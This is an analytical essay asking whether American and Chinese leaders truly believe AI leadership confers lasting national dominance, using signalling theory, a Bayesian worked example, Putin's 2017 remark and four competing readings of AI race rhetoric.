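# Do American and Chinese leaders believe that AI leadership decides national power?

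## What it would mean to believe that AI is decisive, and how such a belief can be detected

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human thought, from recognising images to writing software. The United States and China lead the field, and politicians in both countries and in Russia have said that the leading country will dominate the world economy, the battlefield or both. Russian president Vladimir Putin made the best-known version of this claim in September 2017, when he told schoolchildren that the leader in AI will rule the world.

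It matters whether leaders mean this, because a sincere believer might do dangerous things. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that AI can deliver that kind of dominance. But they point out that a rival government might be tempted to strike first if it believed AI could, and believed the United States was about to get there. A government that took the same words as salesmanship would not have that reason to strike. Leaders could be wrong in either direction about whether AI is decisive, so what they believe is a separate question.

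### The strong sense and the weak sense

People use "decisive" for two different beliefs about AI. In the strong sense, the state that leads in AI gains a lasting dominance that others cannot undo. Patell and Guest call this a "decisive strategic advantage" and define it, following a forthcoming work by Coates, as a state's ability "to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power" and to hold that position indefinitely. In the weak sense, AI is important but not strategically decisive. It adds a great deal to wealth and military strength, as electricity did, but a state that trails can live with that or catch up.

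Someone who holds the strong belief has to think that a lead compounds, so that a small head start in building capable systems grows into a large one instead of disappearing as competitors copy each advance within months. He also has to think that an advantage in software becomes an advantage in military force, even against an opponent with nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest are sceptical of this last point because the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike below a disastrous level, which would require meeting many demanding technical conditions. Someone who accepts that a lead compounds but rejects the claim that it can overcome nuclear retaliation holds a version of the weak belief, however excited he sounds.

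Timing makes the belief harder to detect. A politician may think that today's chatbots and targeting software are merely useful, but that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, will be decisive. He will behave like a strong believer now if he expects AGI in two years, but his budget will look much like anyone else's if he expects it in thirty. Belief also comes in degrees. A president who gives the strong sense a one-in-ten chance of being right might still spend a good deal on AI as insurance, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that spending from conviction.

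Strong and weak believers alike subsidise laboratories, court AI companies, call the technology historic and say they want to be first, so none of these actions shows which belief a leader holds. The two beliefs lead to different choices when leadership in AI conflicts with something else a leader wants. A leader whose country is ahead and who holds the strong belief should refuse to sell his rival the advanced chips that train AI models, whatever the rival offers on tariffs or farm purchases, because no trade deal makes up for permanent subordination. A leader in the same position who holds the weak belief will treat chips as one more thing to bargain with, and will sell some of them if the rival offers enough in return.

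A leader who holds the strong belief and whose country is behind should treat the gap as an emergency. He should put money and electricity into the largest models at the expense of other programmes or, if he cannot catch up, try to stop the leading country by treaty, sabotage or force. A weak believer in the same position can accept being behind and concentrate on diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use in factories, hospitals and the armed forces. Interest in a joint slowdown is harder to interpret. A strong believer who is losing has good reason to want one, while one who is winning would want it only with inspections that bind the other side. A weak believer might want one for safety reasons unrelated to the rivalry.

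"Leaders" here means the US president, vice president and cabinet, and in China Xi Jinping, the general secretary of the Communist Party, and the Politburo, the party's top policy body. Legislators, commissions, ministries and companies shape what these people hear, but a commission's report does not prove what a president believes. Governments themselves blur the line between the state and companies. Patell and Guest quote research by Xiao on Chinese military researchers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company whose AlphaGo program surpassed human players at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. Trump and Xi may meet Putin together in November 2026, but Russia is well behind both countries in AI, so Putin's beliefs matter here mainly through how others use his words.

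A belief has to be attributed to a particular person at a particular time. Patell and Guest call one reason for this the type shift problem, in which a state's intentions can swing because new people take office or because the same people change their minds, perhaps as great power comes within reach. Opinions about technology can change in the same ways. A speech from 2017 is therefore weak evidence of what the speaker thinks in 2026, and almost no evidence of what his successor thinks.

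### What words and acts are worth as evidence

Leaders usually talk about AI to a particular audience, such as voters, investors, a legislature with a budget to pass, officials who need a slogan, or a foreign rival. With nearly all of these audiences, a leader who thinks AI is important but not decisive could still find it useful to call it decisive. Scholars of international relations call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by making them, whether or not he believes them. A costly signal, by contrast, is an act that requires a sacrifice someone without the belief would be unlikely to make.

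Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, an appreciation of the Columbia University political scientist's career, traces the distinction to a 1970 book. In it, Jervis separated signals that an actor can send "on the cheap" from what he called indices, behaviour too expensive or too much a part of the actor to fake. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, then modelled two ways a leader might make a threat or promise believable. A leader can tie his hands by committing himself in public, so that he loses political support at home if he backs down. Or he can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. He acknowledged that real crises do not always follow this logic, and called the mismatch a puzzle.

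CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied this work to AI in 2023 and added two more types: costs that fall due in instalments, such as tracking how data centres use AI chips, and costs that the sender can recover later, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret. Its examples mostly concern how a government could show that it will handle AI responsibly. The theory needs some adjustment to show that a government thinks AI will settle the balance of power.

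Signalling theory is about messages that one state means another to read. A leader who approves a power station for data centres is not trying to show researchers what he believes. Jervis's older idea of an index fits this case better, because an index reveals something about the actor whether he intends it or not. Even a large sacrifice is evidence of the belief only if a person without the belief would refuse to make it. A president who likes tariffs, or who wants to please domestic chipmakers, may restrict trade in chips without any view on AGI. Keren Yarhi-Milo, who studies how governments judge each other's intentions, sets out the standard argument for watching armaments. When a state cuts its own military capability without asking for anything in return, the cut is credible evidence of its intentions because it reduces the state's ability to fight. The nearest equivalent in AI is a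 decision to give a rival the means to catch up.

During the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union pressed the Western powers to leave the city, Soviet material actions changed the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve more than Soviet statements did. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) found this by applying statistical learning to more than 18,000 declassified documents. Private statements had a larger effect than public ones, which were noisier. The study measures what persuaded American officials, who might have been wrong, so it supports ranking the evidence in this order but doesn't prove that the order is right.

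Public speech can still be evidence of what leaders believe. After invading Iraq in 2003, American forces captured a large archive of recordings of Saddam Hussein's private meetings. The hostile view of the world he expressed in them was largely the same as the one he expressed in public, though he was more willing to admit complications in private. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to assume that leaders' public rhetoric hides different beliefs.

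*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models crises in which a threatened state can arm, find allies or strike first, as well as stand firm or give way. In this model, even statements that carry no direct penalty change what others think of the speaker's intentions. The model also allows for wars that break out because a determined state kept quiet when speaking up would have avoided them. This suggests that a leader who thought AI would bring lasting dominance might prefer not to say so, for fear of spurring rivals on, and that this silence would look the same as indifference.

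Several kinds of evidence are better than a single speech. One is consistency, meaning whether a leader says the same thing to party officials, foreign investors and schoolchildren, or makes the strong claim only to audiences that like it. Private remarks, leaked or recalled in memoirs, are better evidence than public ones, provided that the person who reports them has no stake in the story. The best evidence is a choice that requires a leader to give up something he visibly wants. Observers can also be misled by their own expectations. Snyder sums up Jervis's central finding on perception as that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see, and to overestimate how far their opponents intend the harm they cause. An American official who is already sure that Beijing wants to rule the world through AI will find confirmation in almost any Chinese document, and a Chinese official who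 is equally sure about Washington will find it in almost any American one.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why an act can be stronger evidence of belief than a speech. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader holds the strong belief. The leader then says in a speech that whoever wins in AI wins the century. The observer estimates that a believer would give such a speech with 90% probability, and a non-believer with 75% probability, since he also likes applause and needs his budget passed.

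The rule for updating, Bayes' theorem, is simplest in odds:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if he believes ÷ probability of the evidence if he does not)

The odds start at 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. The speech multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2. Odds of 1.2 to 1 are a probability of 1.2 ÷ 2.2, so the speech raises the estimate only slightly, to about 55%.

Suppose the leader then turns down a lucrative trade deal because it would have given the rival advanced chips. The observer thinks that a believer would do this with probability 0.6 and a non-believer with probability 0.2. The odds go up by a factor of 3, from 1.2 to 3.6, and the probability rises to 3.6 ÷ 4.6, about 78%. The refusal is much stronger evidence than the speech, even though a believer was less likely to turn down the deal (0.6) than to give the speech (0.9), because a non-believer is only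 a third as likely as a believer to turn down the deal.

If the leader had accepted the deal instead, the observer would have multiplied by 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or one half. The estimate would then have dropped to about 38%, below where it started, despite the speech.

The easiest mistake to make with this method is to count each repetition of a speech as new evidence. Ten such speeches, counted this way, would take the observer from 50% to about 86%. But the same motive produces all ten, since a non-believer who found the line useful once will use it again. After the first speech, the others add very little evidence unless the audience changes in a way that should have made the leader drop the line.

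The result also depends heavily on the invented 0.2 probability that a non-believer would turn down the deal. If non-believers would turn it down half the time, perhaps because a powerful lobby at home wants them to, the act is no stronger evidence than the speech was, and the estimate ends near 59%. Most of the argument about real leaders is over this kind of probability, because people can agree on what a government did and still disagree about how likely it was to do the same thing for some other reason.

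### Putin's remark of 1 September 2017

The most quoted sentence on AI and national power is a good test of the method. Putin said it in Yaroslavl on the first day of the Russian school year, during a televised "open lesson" that more than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online. An official notice, RIA News' *President of Russia* (2017), describes a career-guidance forum for talented pupils, attended by the space agency Roskosmos, the nuclear company Rosatom and the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre.

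Sherwin (2017), in *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren*, noted that regional elections were due that month and a presidential election the following March, and that many of that spring's anti-corruption protesters were young. Alexander Baunov of the Carnegie centre in Moscow told her there was "no doubt" the lesson was part of Putin's campaign.

The Kremlin's English transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), contains Putin's opening remarks. He told the pupils that other countries had larger populations and better technology, and that Russia needed qualitatively new advances to keep its sovereignty. He listed space, new energy sources, transport, biology and cognitive science as promising fields of work, but not AI. He spoke about AI later in the event, and news organisations published slightly different translations of what he said.

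In one of the fuller versions of his remarks, from the American news site GantNews, Putin called AI the future of all mankind and spoke of huge opportunities and of threats that are hard to foresee. He then said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." He added that no single "pair of hands" should have a monopoly, and that if Russia took the lead it would share the technology with the world, as it did with atomic technology. According to the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler of the world'* (2017), he also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that the side whose drones lost would have to surrender.

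Taken alone, the famous sentence states the strong belief plainly, but the rest of the passage makes it less clear that Putin held it. Someone who really expected AI to make its owner ruler of the world would be unlikely to offer to give it away. But the offer applied only if Russia came first, which was a remote prospect in 2017, so he gave up nothing by making it. The nuclear comparison also fits either reading, since Russia sells reactors abroad but keeps its warheads. A strong believer in a trailing country would warn against monopoly, but so would a president who wanted to sound responsible in front of children. In the terms of the worked example, a believer and a non-believer would have been about equally likely to speak as Putin did, so the remark should hardly change an estimate of what he believed.

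His remarks on other occasions point towards the weak sense. Six weeks earlier, a pupil at a school for gifted children in Sochi asked him about biotechnology. He replied that it was a key area of development "along with digital technologies and artificial intelligence", according to the Kremlin's *Meeting with students from Sirius Educational Centre* (2017). The audience was much the same, but he treated AI as one important field among several. Three years later he told AI Journey, an AI conference in Moscow, that AI was the basis of humanity's next leap forward and that its dangers, like those of nuclear energy, depended on how carefully people used it, according to extracts published as *Человек должен контролировать машины* ("Man must control the machines").

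Putin's later speeches focus on dependence. HSE, a Moscow university, reported that he told the Valdai Club, an annual foreign policy forum, that AI platforms were mostly foreign and that Russia had to build its own "sovereign" AI. The Russian authorities turned such statements into school material, as they had the 2017 event. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024) describes a lesson on the subject that includes a video in which an official named Kovalchuk explained how much energy AI needs and said that all wars are about resources. Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* reports that Putin told AI Journey in 2025 that Russia's growing nuclear power would let it keep expanding its computing capacity.

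Putin's actions were modest for a man who had said that the leader in AI would rule the world. More than two years passed before he signed a national AI strategy, in decree No. 490 of 10 October 2019. The *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019), in CSET's translation, orders officials to draw up a federal AI project, report to him every year and set aside money in the federal budgets from 2020 to 2030, but the budget clause gives no sum. The decree is weak evidence of whether he believed his claim, because many governments that did not seek dominance adopted AI strategies in the same years. It doesn't refute the strong belief either. Russia could not have matched American or Chinese spending, and a believer with no chance of winning might well spend little and warn against monopoly. Still, Putin's remark, years after Yaroslavl, that the platforms were mostly foreign sounds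 more like worry about relying on other countries' technology than a belief that Russia had lost the contest for world power.

Putin's statement that whoever leads in AI will rule the world got more attention abroad than the passage around it. On 4 September 2017, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, responded on Twitter that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He listed China first among the competitors, ahead of Russia. China was drawing attention because its government had published a plan that July to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Moscow Times reported the exchange in *After Putin's AI Comments, Elon Musk Imagines World War III* (2017). Meyer (2017) complained the same day, in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, that some "more excitable outlets" had portrayed Putin as threatening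 to take over the world with AI, and quoted Putin's warning against monopoly to correct them.

The correction did not spread as far. The American defence press picked up the line, as in The War Zone's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, which used it to introduce a debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the *Texas National Security Review*, a journal that people in American defence policy read, published *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. Its opening paragraph quotes Putin on opportunities, threats and the ruler of the world, but omits his warning against monopoly and his offer to share. Chinese readers of the state broadcaster CGTN got a fuller account. Wang's *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule the world*, based on Associated Press copy, put the domination line in the headline but kept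 the warning, the offer and the remarks about drones.

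## Four readings of the rhetoric

Trump's version of Putin's sentence is shorter: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes it in describing how the idea of a race with China took hold in the United States. People who study such statements interpret them differently. Some think leaders in Washington and Beijing mean them literally. Others think leaders, especially Chinese ones, see AI as a very useful technology that will not decide who rules the world. Critics of race talk think people use it to bring in money, keep regulators away or strengthen a negotiating position. A fourth possibility is that leaders have no settled belief.

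Most people who have argued for one of these readings are researchers, journalists or campaigners. Many write about companies, or about "Washington" and "Beijing" as wholes, so their arguments often need some adapting before they apply to a US president or to Xi.

### Leaders mean it

American writers who want their country to race have given the fullest explanation of why AI might bring lasting dominance. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) collected their statements in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* and named the shared position the dominance doctrine. It concerns superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, which its adherents think could arrive within a few years.

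The argument starts with the claim that AI systems will at some point be able to do most of the work of improving AI, and that from then on the skill and number of human researchers will no longer limit the pace. A shortage of chips or electricity still might, but the systems could help with that, for example by designing better chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who set out this case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, thought it plausible that in such a period "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

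Some invented numbers show why months could matter so much. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one of them six months behind, and the ability of the best AI systems doubles at a steady rate. Then

leader's advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the follower is six months behind and capability doubles once a year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times (2^(6/12)) as capable as the follower's. If AI researchers shorten the doubling time to one month, capability doubles six times in that lag, and the leader's systems are 64 times as capable. The follower has not slowed down and is still six months behind, but it faces a far stronger opponent. If the leader's better systems also speed up its research relative to the follower's, the lag itself grows.

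The doctrine must then explain how better software becomes military force. Its adherents expect superhuman hacking that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, enormous drone swarms, and factories that multiply output without workers. Aschenbrenner claimed the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A state in that position could force every rival to close its AI programme, by threat or by attack, and so make its lead permanent.

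Few of these writers say they want a war. Aschenbrenner proposed that once it was clear America would win, the United States should offer China guarantees of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on the technology. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, hoped that democracies might turn their superiority into a "durable advantage" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amadori and colleagues point out that the adherents do not promise that the democracies will prevail, and that they take China seriously as a competitor. The adherents also assume that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it.

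None of these writers is a head of government. The best claim that their belief reached senior officials concerns the Biden administration, and it comes from a critic of race talk. According to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key members of the administration grew worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The view spread in policy circles that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's "high command" came back to China. If this is right, some American officials held the strong belief in full, though it does not follow that Trump's cabinet shares it.

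For Beijing, the fullest case is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Jamestown argues that the party wants frontier breakthroughs so that China has general intelligence under its own control, and wants diffusion of existing AI because visible benefits earn the party legitimacy and give companies revenue. It calls these "two inseparable pillars" of a single strategy, and rejects the contrast many observers draw between an America that chases AGI and a China that puts existing AI to work in factories. On this view, evidence that China cares about diffusion doesn't show that it has given up on AGI.

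Jamestown supports this with decisions from the State Council's 2017 AI plan to its "AI+" plan of August 2025, which set targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute devoted to general AI. In 2023 the city issued measures to pool computing power and pay for research on large models, and Anhui province helped run a national AGI competition that drew more than 300 project teams. Xi addressed the Politburo on AI in 2018 and again in April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that many observers regarded as close to the American frontier. Xi's own words are less direct evidence, since Jamestown concedes that he did not use the term AGI in 2018 and infers the ambition from his call for frontier research.

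Jamestown's conclusion is also narrower than the dominance doctrine. A government can badly want AGI, and see it as a lever of international power, without expecting the first country to have it to stay on top for good. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports more recent statements. A top Chinese official described AI in September 2026 as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, and Xi has said AI will determine whether China can compete globally. These statements suggest high stakes, but a country that can't compete could be in serious trouble without being permanently subordinate.

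On this reading, if each government expects the other to race, each has a reason to do so, whether or not either is right about what AI will be able to do. At a conference panel on technology broadcast by Sinica Podcast, one speaker said "rivalry" was the right word for US–China relations "because both sides believe it is".

If leaders mean it, we should expect their governments to guard the best AI much as they guard nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. A government that accepted both would not willingly help a rival catch up. Rendall and colleagues therefore compare present policy with the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy,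 Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a state seriously preparing for a war with AI weapons would also restrict what third countries, even friendly ones, can get, since they might pass on smuggled chips or fall victim to spies.

Such a government would also be very reluctant to slow down, even if it thought the technology unsafe. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both understand the danger but each is more afraid of the other getting there first. Katzke and Futerman start from similar premises and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence would be decisive, a race raises the risk of a war between great powers and of losing control of the technology, so a rational believer should see that racing is self-defeating. This reading therefore predicts either a sprint or a serious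 attempt at a binding agreement, and half-hearted policies would be hard for it to explain.

The prediction is clearest for the country that is behind. At a Washington event in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why AI had not already done more to destabilise US-China relations. He said that if he were Xi and had listened to the American laboratories, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". Rinehart (2025) reports in *China's AI Strategy* that the panel left the question largely unanswered, and argues that Beijing is pursuing different goals.

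### Leaders think AI is important but not decisive

Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that American officials and researchers are preoccupied with AGI while Chinese policymakers want to put AI into every part of the economy as fast as they can. He relies chiefly on the official account of the Politburo's April 2025 study session, which Jamestown also cites. State television highlighted an "application-oriented approach" in its headline, and Xi emphasized China's data, complete industrial system and huge market. Rinehart also cites the national legislature's annual sessions, where some delegates enthusiastically supported an AGI moonshot in 2023, but a year later most regarded AGI as a distant goal with little bearing on China's economic problems.

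Several specialists on China take a similar view. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. According to Transformer, this comparison suggests that Chinese policymakers see AI as closer to electricity than to a nuclear weapon. A leader who thinks of AI this way will worry much more about being slow to use it than about who has the best model in a given month.

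Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford University, also sees a cultural difference. In America AGI is a heroic story in which one laboratory crosses a frontier and humanity enters a new era, and he does not find that story in most Chinese discussion. The Chinese term for AGI is less dramatic, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the idea of a two-sided AGI race "powerful, yet misleading" and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. VandeHei (2026) adds a political motive in *Inside China's mind on AI*. Chinese officials, he writes, want AI in use at every level of the economy where they can monitor and steer it, and a technology they can't steer would be less useful to them, however powerful.

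In *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, identifies three contests that Chinese companies have entered. The first is efficiency. DeepSeek and its competitors redesign models to need less computing. They also store a model's numbers with fewer digits, which can halve its memory use with little loss of quality. The second is adoption. Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and then sell services around them. The third is physical integration, where robotaxis, delivery drones, humanoid robots and phones that operate their own apps draw on China's cheap manufacturing.

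Chan attributes the pattern partly to official belief and partly to limited computing power. Beijing steers companies towards adoption and robotics, which suggests that officials value them. But American export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American computing power, so they would work on efficiency whatever their government thought of AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, makes the same point more positively, saying that diffusion suits a country with strong industry, plenty of sector-specific data and many mid-level engineers.

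The AI+ plan calls for foundation models and for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, throughout the economy. Jamestown counts such systems as steps towards AGI, so it thinks the plan made AGI a matter of national planning. Transformer counts them as useful software and notes that the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In choosing between these readings, the plan's exact wording matters less than what Chinese officials think the agents will lead to.

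If Chinese leaders hold this belief, they need some reason to be calm about trailing. The physicist Steve Hsu offered one after talking to investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024. According to a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern summarising Hsu's account, later reprinted in the AI newsletter Obsolete, people in China had a "quiet confidence" that they could catch up on anything important within a few years and then outcompete the inventors on cost, as the carmaker BYD did with Tesla. They saw no Chinese Manhattan Project, and nobody wanted to propose spending a billion dollars on one training run without explicit enthusiasm from the very top. This evidence is second-hand and predates DeepSeek's breakthrough, but it explains how a government could hear the same forecasts as Washington and not panic.

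Opinions in Chinese industry have since moved. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) noted that the leaders of Chinese laboratories were talking openly about AI that improves itself. His impression was that Chinese companies had become "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they now expect AI to match people but not to far surpass them. The difference matters because the dominance doctrine depends on superintelligence. Someone can expect AGI soon and still think that a country can manage without the best version.

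The belief also has intellectual support outside China. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to automate much or perhaps nearly all human work without producing weapons that let one country prevail over all the others. Rendall and colleagues worry about a race, but they report several arguments on this side. Inventions still have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything, and espionage might make any lead short-lived. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear-armed states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

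Some of Trump's advisers belong in this camp. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI "czar", defined winning as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. AI Frontiers calls this commercial view of victory mercantilist and compares the race to one for oil rather than nuclear weapons.

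A government that thinks this way will use access to its chips as a bargaining tool, and it may sell chips to keep foreign developers dependent on its products. It will spend its public AI money mostly on adoption. It will see little harm in publishing a good model if that wins users abroad. It can join a safety agreement with little reluctance, but it has no strong reason to make large concessions for one.

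### Race talk is useful

According to critics of race talk, the main question to ask about a statement on AI supremacy is who benefits from it. Sheehan's point is that Chinese leaders regard AI as an instrument, whereas these critics see the talk itself as the instrument. This reading goes back at least to *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which warned that the rhetoric of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that the rhetoric also reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announced ambition to lead the world.

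In sharper later work, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". In a chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that it was almost entirely US-associated actors who constructed and promoted the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

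The most obvious use of this rhetoric is to win funding. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission had not shown that China was racing. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Defense Department officials and hawkish politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

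Race talk also helps to keep regulation light. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks said the Chinese model showed Trump was right, because the order had burdened American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. Companies make similar arguments. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" that helps American AI firms win the support of their own government and possibly of others. Race talk also lets a president turn a dispute about data centres or consumer protection into one about patriotism.

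The rhetoric can also be a bargaining tactic. A president who tells the world that advanced chips will decide who leads the century can ask a higher price for selling some. He may think the chips are worth far less than he claims, but he has no reason to say so.

Writers who hold this reading focus on Americans, but it also applies to Beijing, and to conciliatory rhetoric as much as to aggressive rhetoric. Lovely concedes that world leaders have an incentive to exaggerate their willingness to cooperate. In July 2026 Xi called for AI to remain under human control and, in the same speech, for countries to oppose "overstretching" the idea of national security, which Mint interprets as a jab at American chip controls. In September a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens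 the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports. A country that is behind gains from persuading others that there should be no race, just as one that is ahead may gain from saying it is winning. Rhetoric can also bring in money in China, as it can in Washington. Some winners of Anhui's AGI competition could claim provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up there, so teams had reason to describe their work as AGI whether or not they expected to build it.

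Leaders may sincerely believe rhetoric that is useful to them. People find it easy to believe things that serve them, and the claim of a missile gap would have helped Kennedy whether or not he believed it. Rendall and colleagues write that some people who promote the race story probably believe it, while others may be deliberately inflating the threat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces the framing of AI as a race to both national security concerns and commercial interests.

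Another difficulty is that most of the evidence is about people who promote the story, while the question here is whether leaders believe it. If a company exaggerates the Chinese threat to win a contract and a president believes the company, the company's talk is instrumental, but the president sincerely holds the strong belief. Transformer's account of the Biden years somewhat resembles this case, with outside experts and industry figures spreading ideas that officials then adopted. To show that a leader himself uses race talk as a tool, critics would have to show that he drops it when it is no longer useful to him.

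Talk of an AI race can also create the belief it is supposed to reflect. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that this statement made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. The motives of whoever first spoke of a race would then hardly matter.

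If leaders use this rhetoric mostly as a tool, their policies should follow the interests it serves. A leader will call AI decisive when he wants a budget passed, and allow chip sales when chipmakers or a trade negotiation give him reason to, without seeing a contradiction. He will publicise achievements that a sincere believer might hide, because the rhetoric only works if people hear it. He will refuse a slowdown that would hurt companies he wants to please, but agree to declarations that require nothing of him.

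### Leaders have no settled belief

Each government's words may not reflect a single belief. No one seems to have defended this as a general account of both governments, so it remains only a possibility, but several writers have argued part of it about Washington. Transformer calls the Trump administration's AI strategy "far less coherent" than Biden's and reports that Trump's officials are divided over whether AGI is close. Rendall and colleagues cite the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently kept to a racing posture.

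A government can lack a settled belief because its members disagree. The Los Angeles Times reported before Xi's visit in September 2026 that Trump's team was split over whether to negotiate with China on AI, and that top officials doubted whether anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. One faction might believe in the dominance doctrine and another in selling American technology everywhere. The government's position would then depend on which officials made each decision, and an outsider who tried to infer "the American belief" from it would arrive at an average that no individual held.

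Beliefs can also change. The Los Angeles Times reported that parts of the Trump administration became alarmed by the latest models during the summer of 2026 and came to support a loose federal framework for releasing them. Attitudes to chips changed more slowly. Phenomenal World (2025), a publication on political economy, traced the weakening of Washington's consensus that national security came before the sale of key technology. It attributed the change to American technology companies reaching the limits of what they could earn under export controls, and to the controls perhaps spurring Chinese innovation as much as they contained it. Neither cause has much to do with whether AI is strategically decisive.

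Signs of disagreement are fainter on the Chinese side, since the party rarely argues in public. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and as jacquesthibs notes, some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a sign of a policy change. Two months earlier Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had written that AI threatened Communist Party rule, while official media continued to defend the pace of development. These positions are compatible, but they might also come from people who want different things.

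A leader may also have no settled view. Hsu's contacts in 2024 thought that China's top leaders were focused on chips, Taiwan and demographics. A leader with those concerns can approve an AI plan without considering whether superintelligence would end the rivalry between states. Perhaps many politicians who say that AI will decide the century have thought little about how it would do so.

This possibility is harder to test than the others because almost any record of contradictions will fit it. Unlike the others, though, it predicts that policy will change when officials leave, when an accident frightens people or when commercial pressure shifts, and that different ministries will pursue conflicting policies at the same time. If a leader held the same position for years, despite staff changes and having to give up things he wanted, that would be strong evidence against it.

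### What each reading predicts

Some of the predictions overlap. For example, a leader who thinks AI is important but not decisive would probably allow chip sales, and so would one who uses talk of an AI race as a tool.

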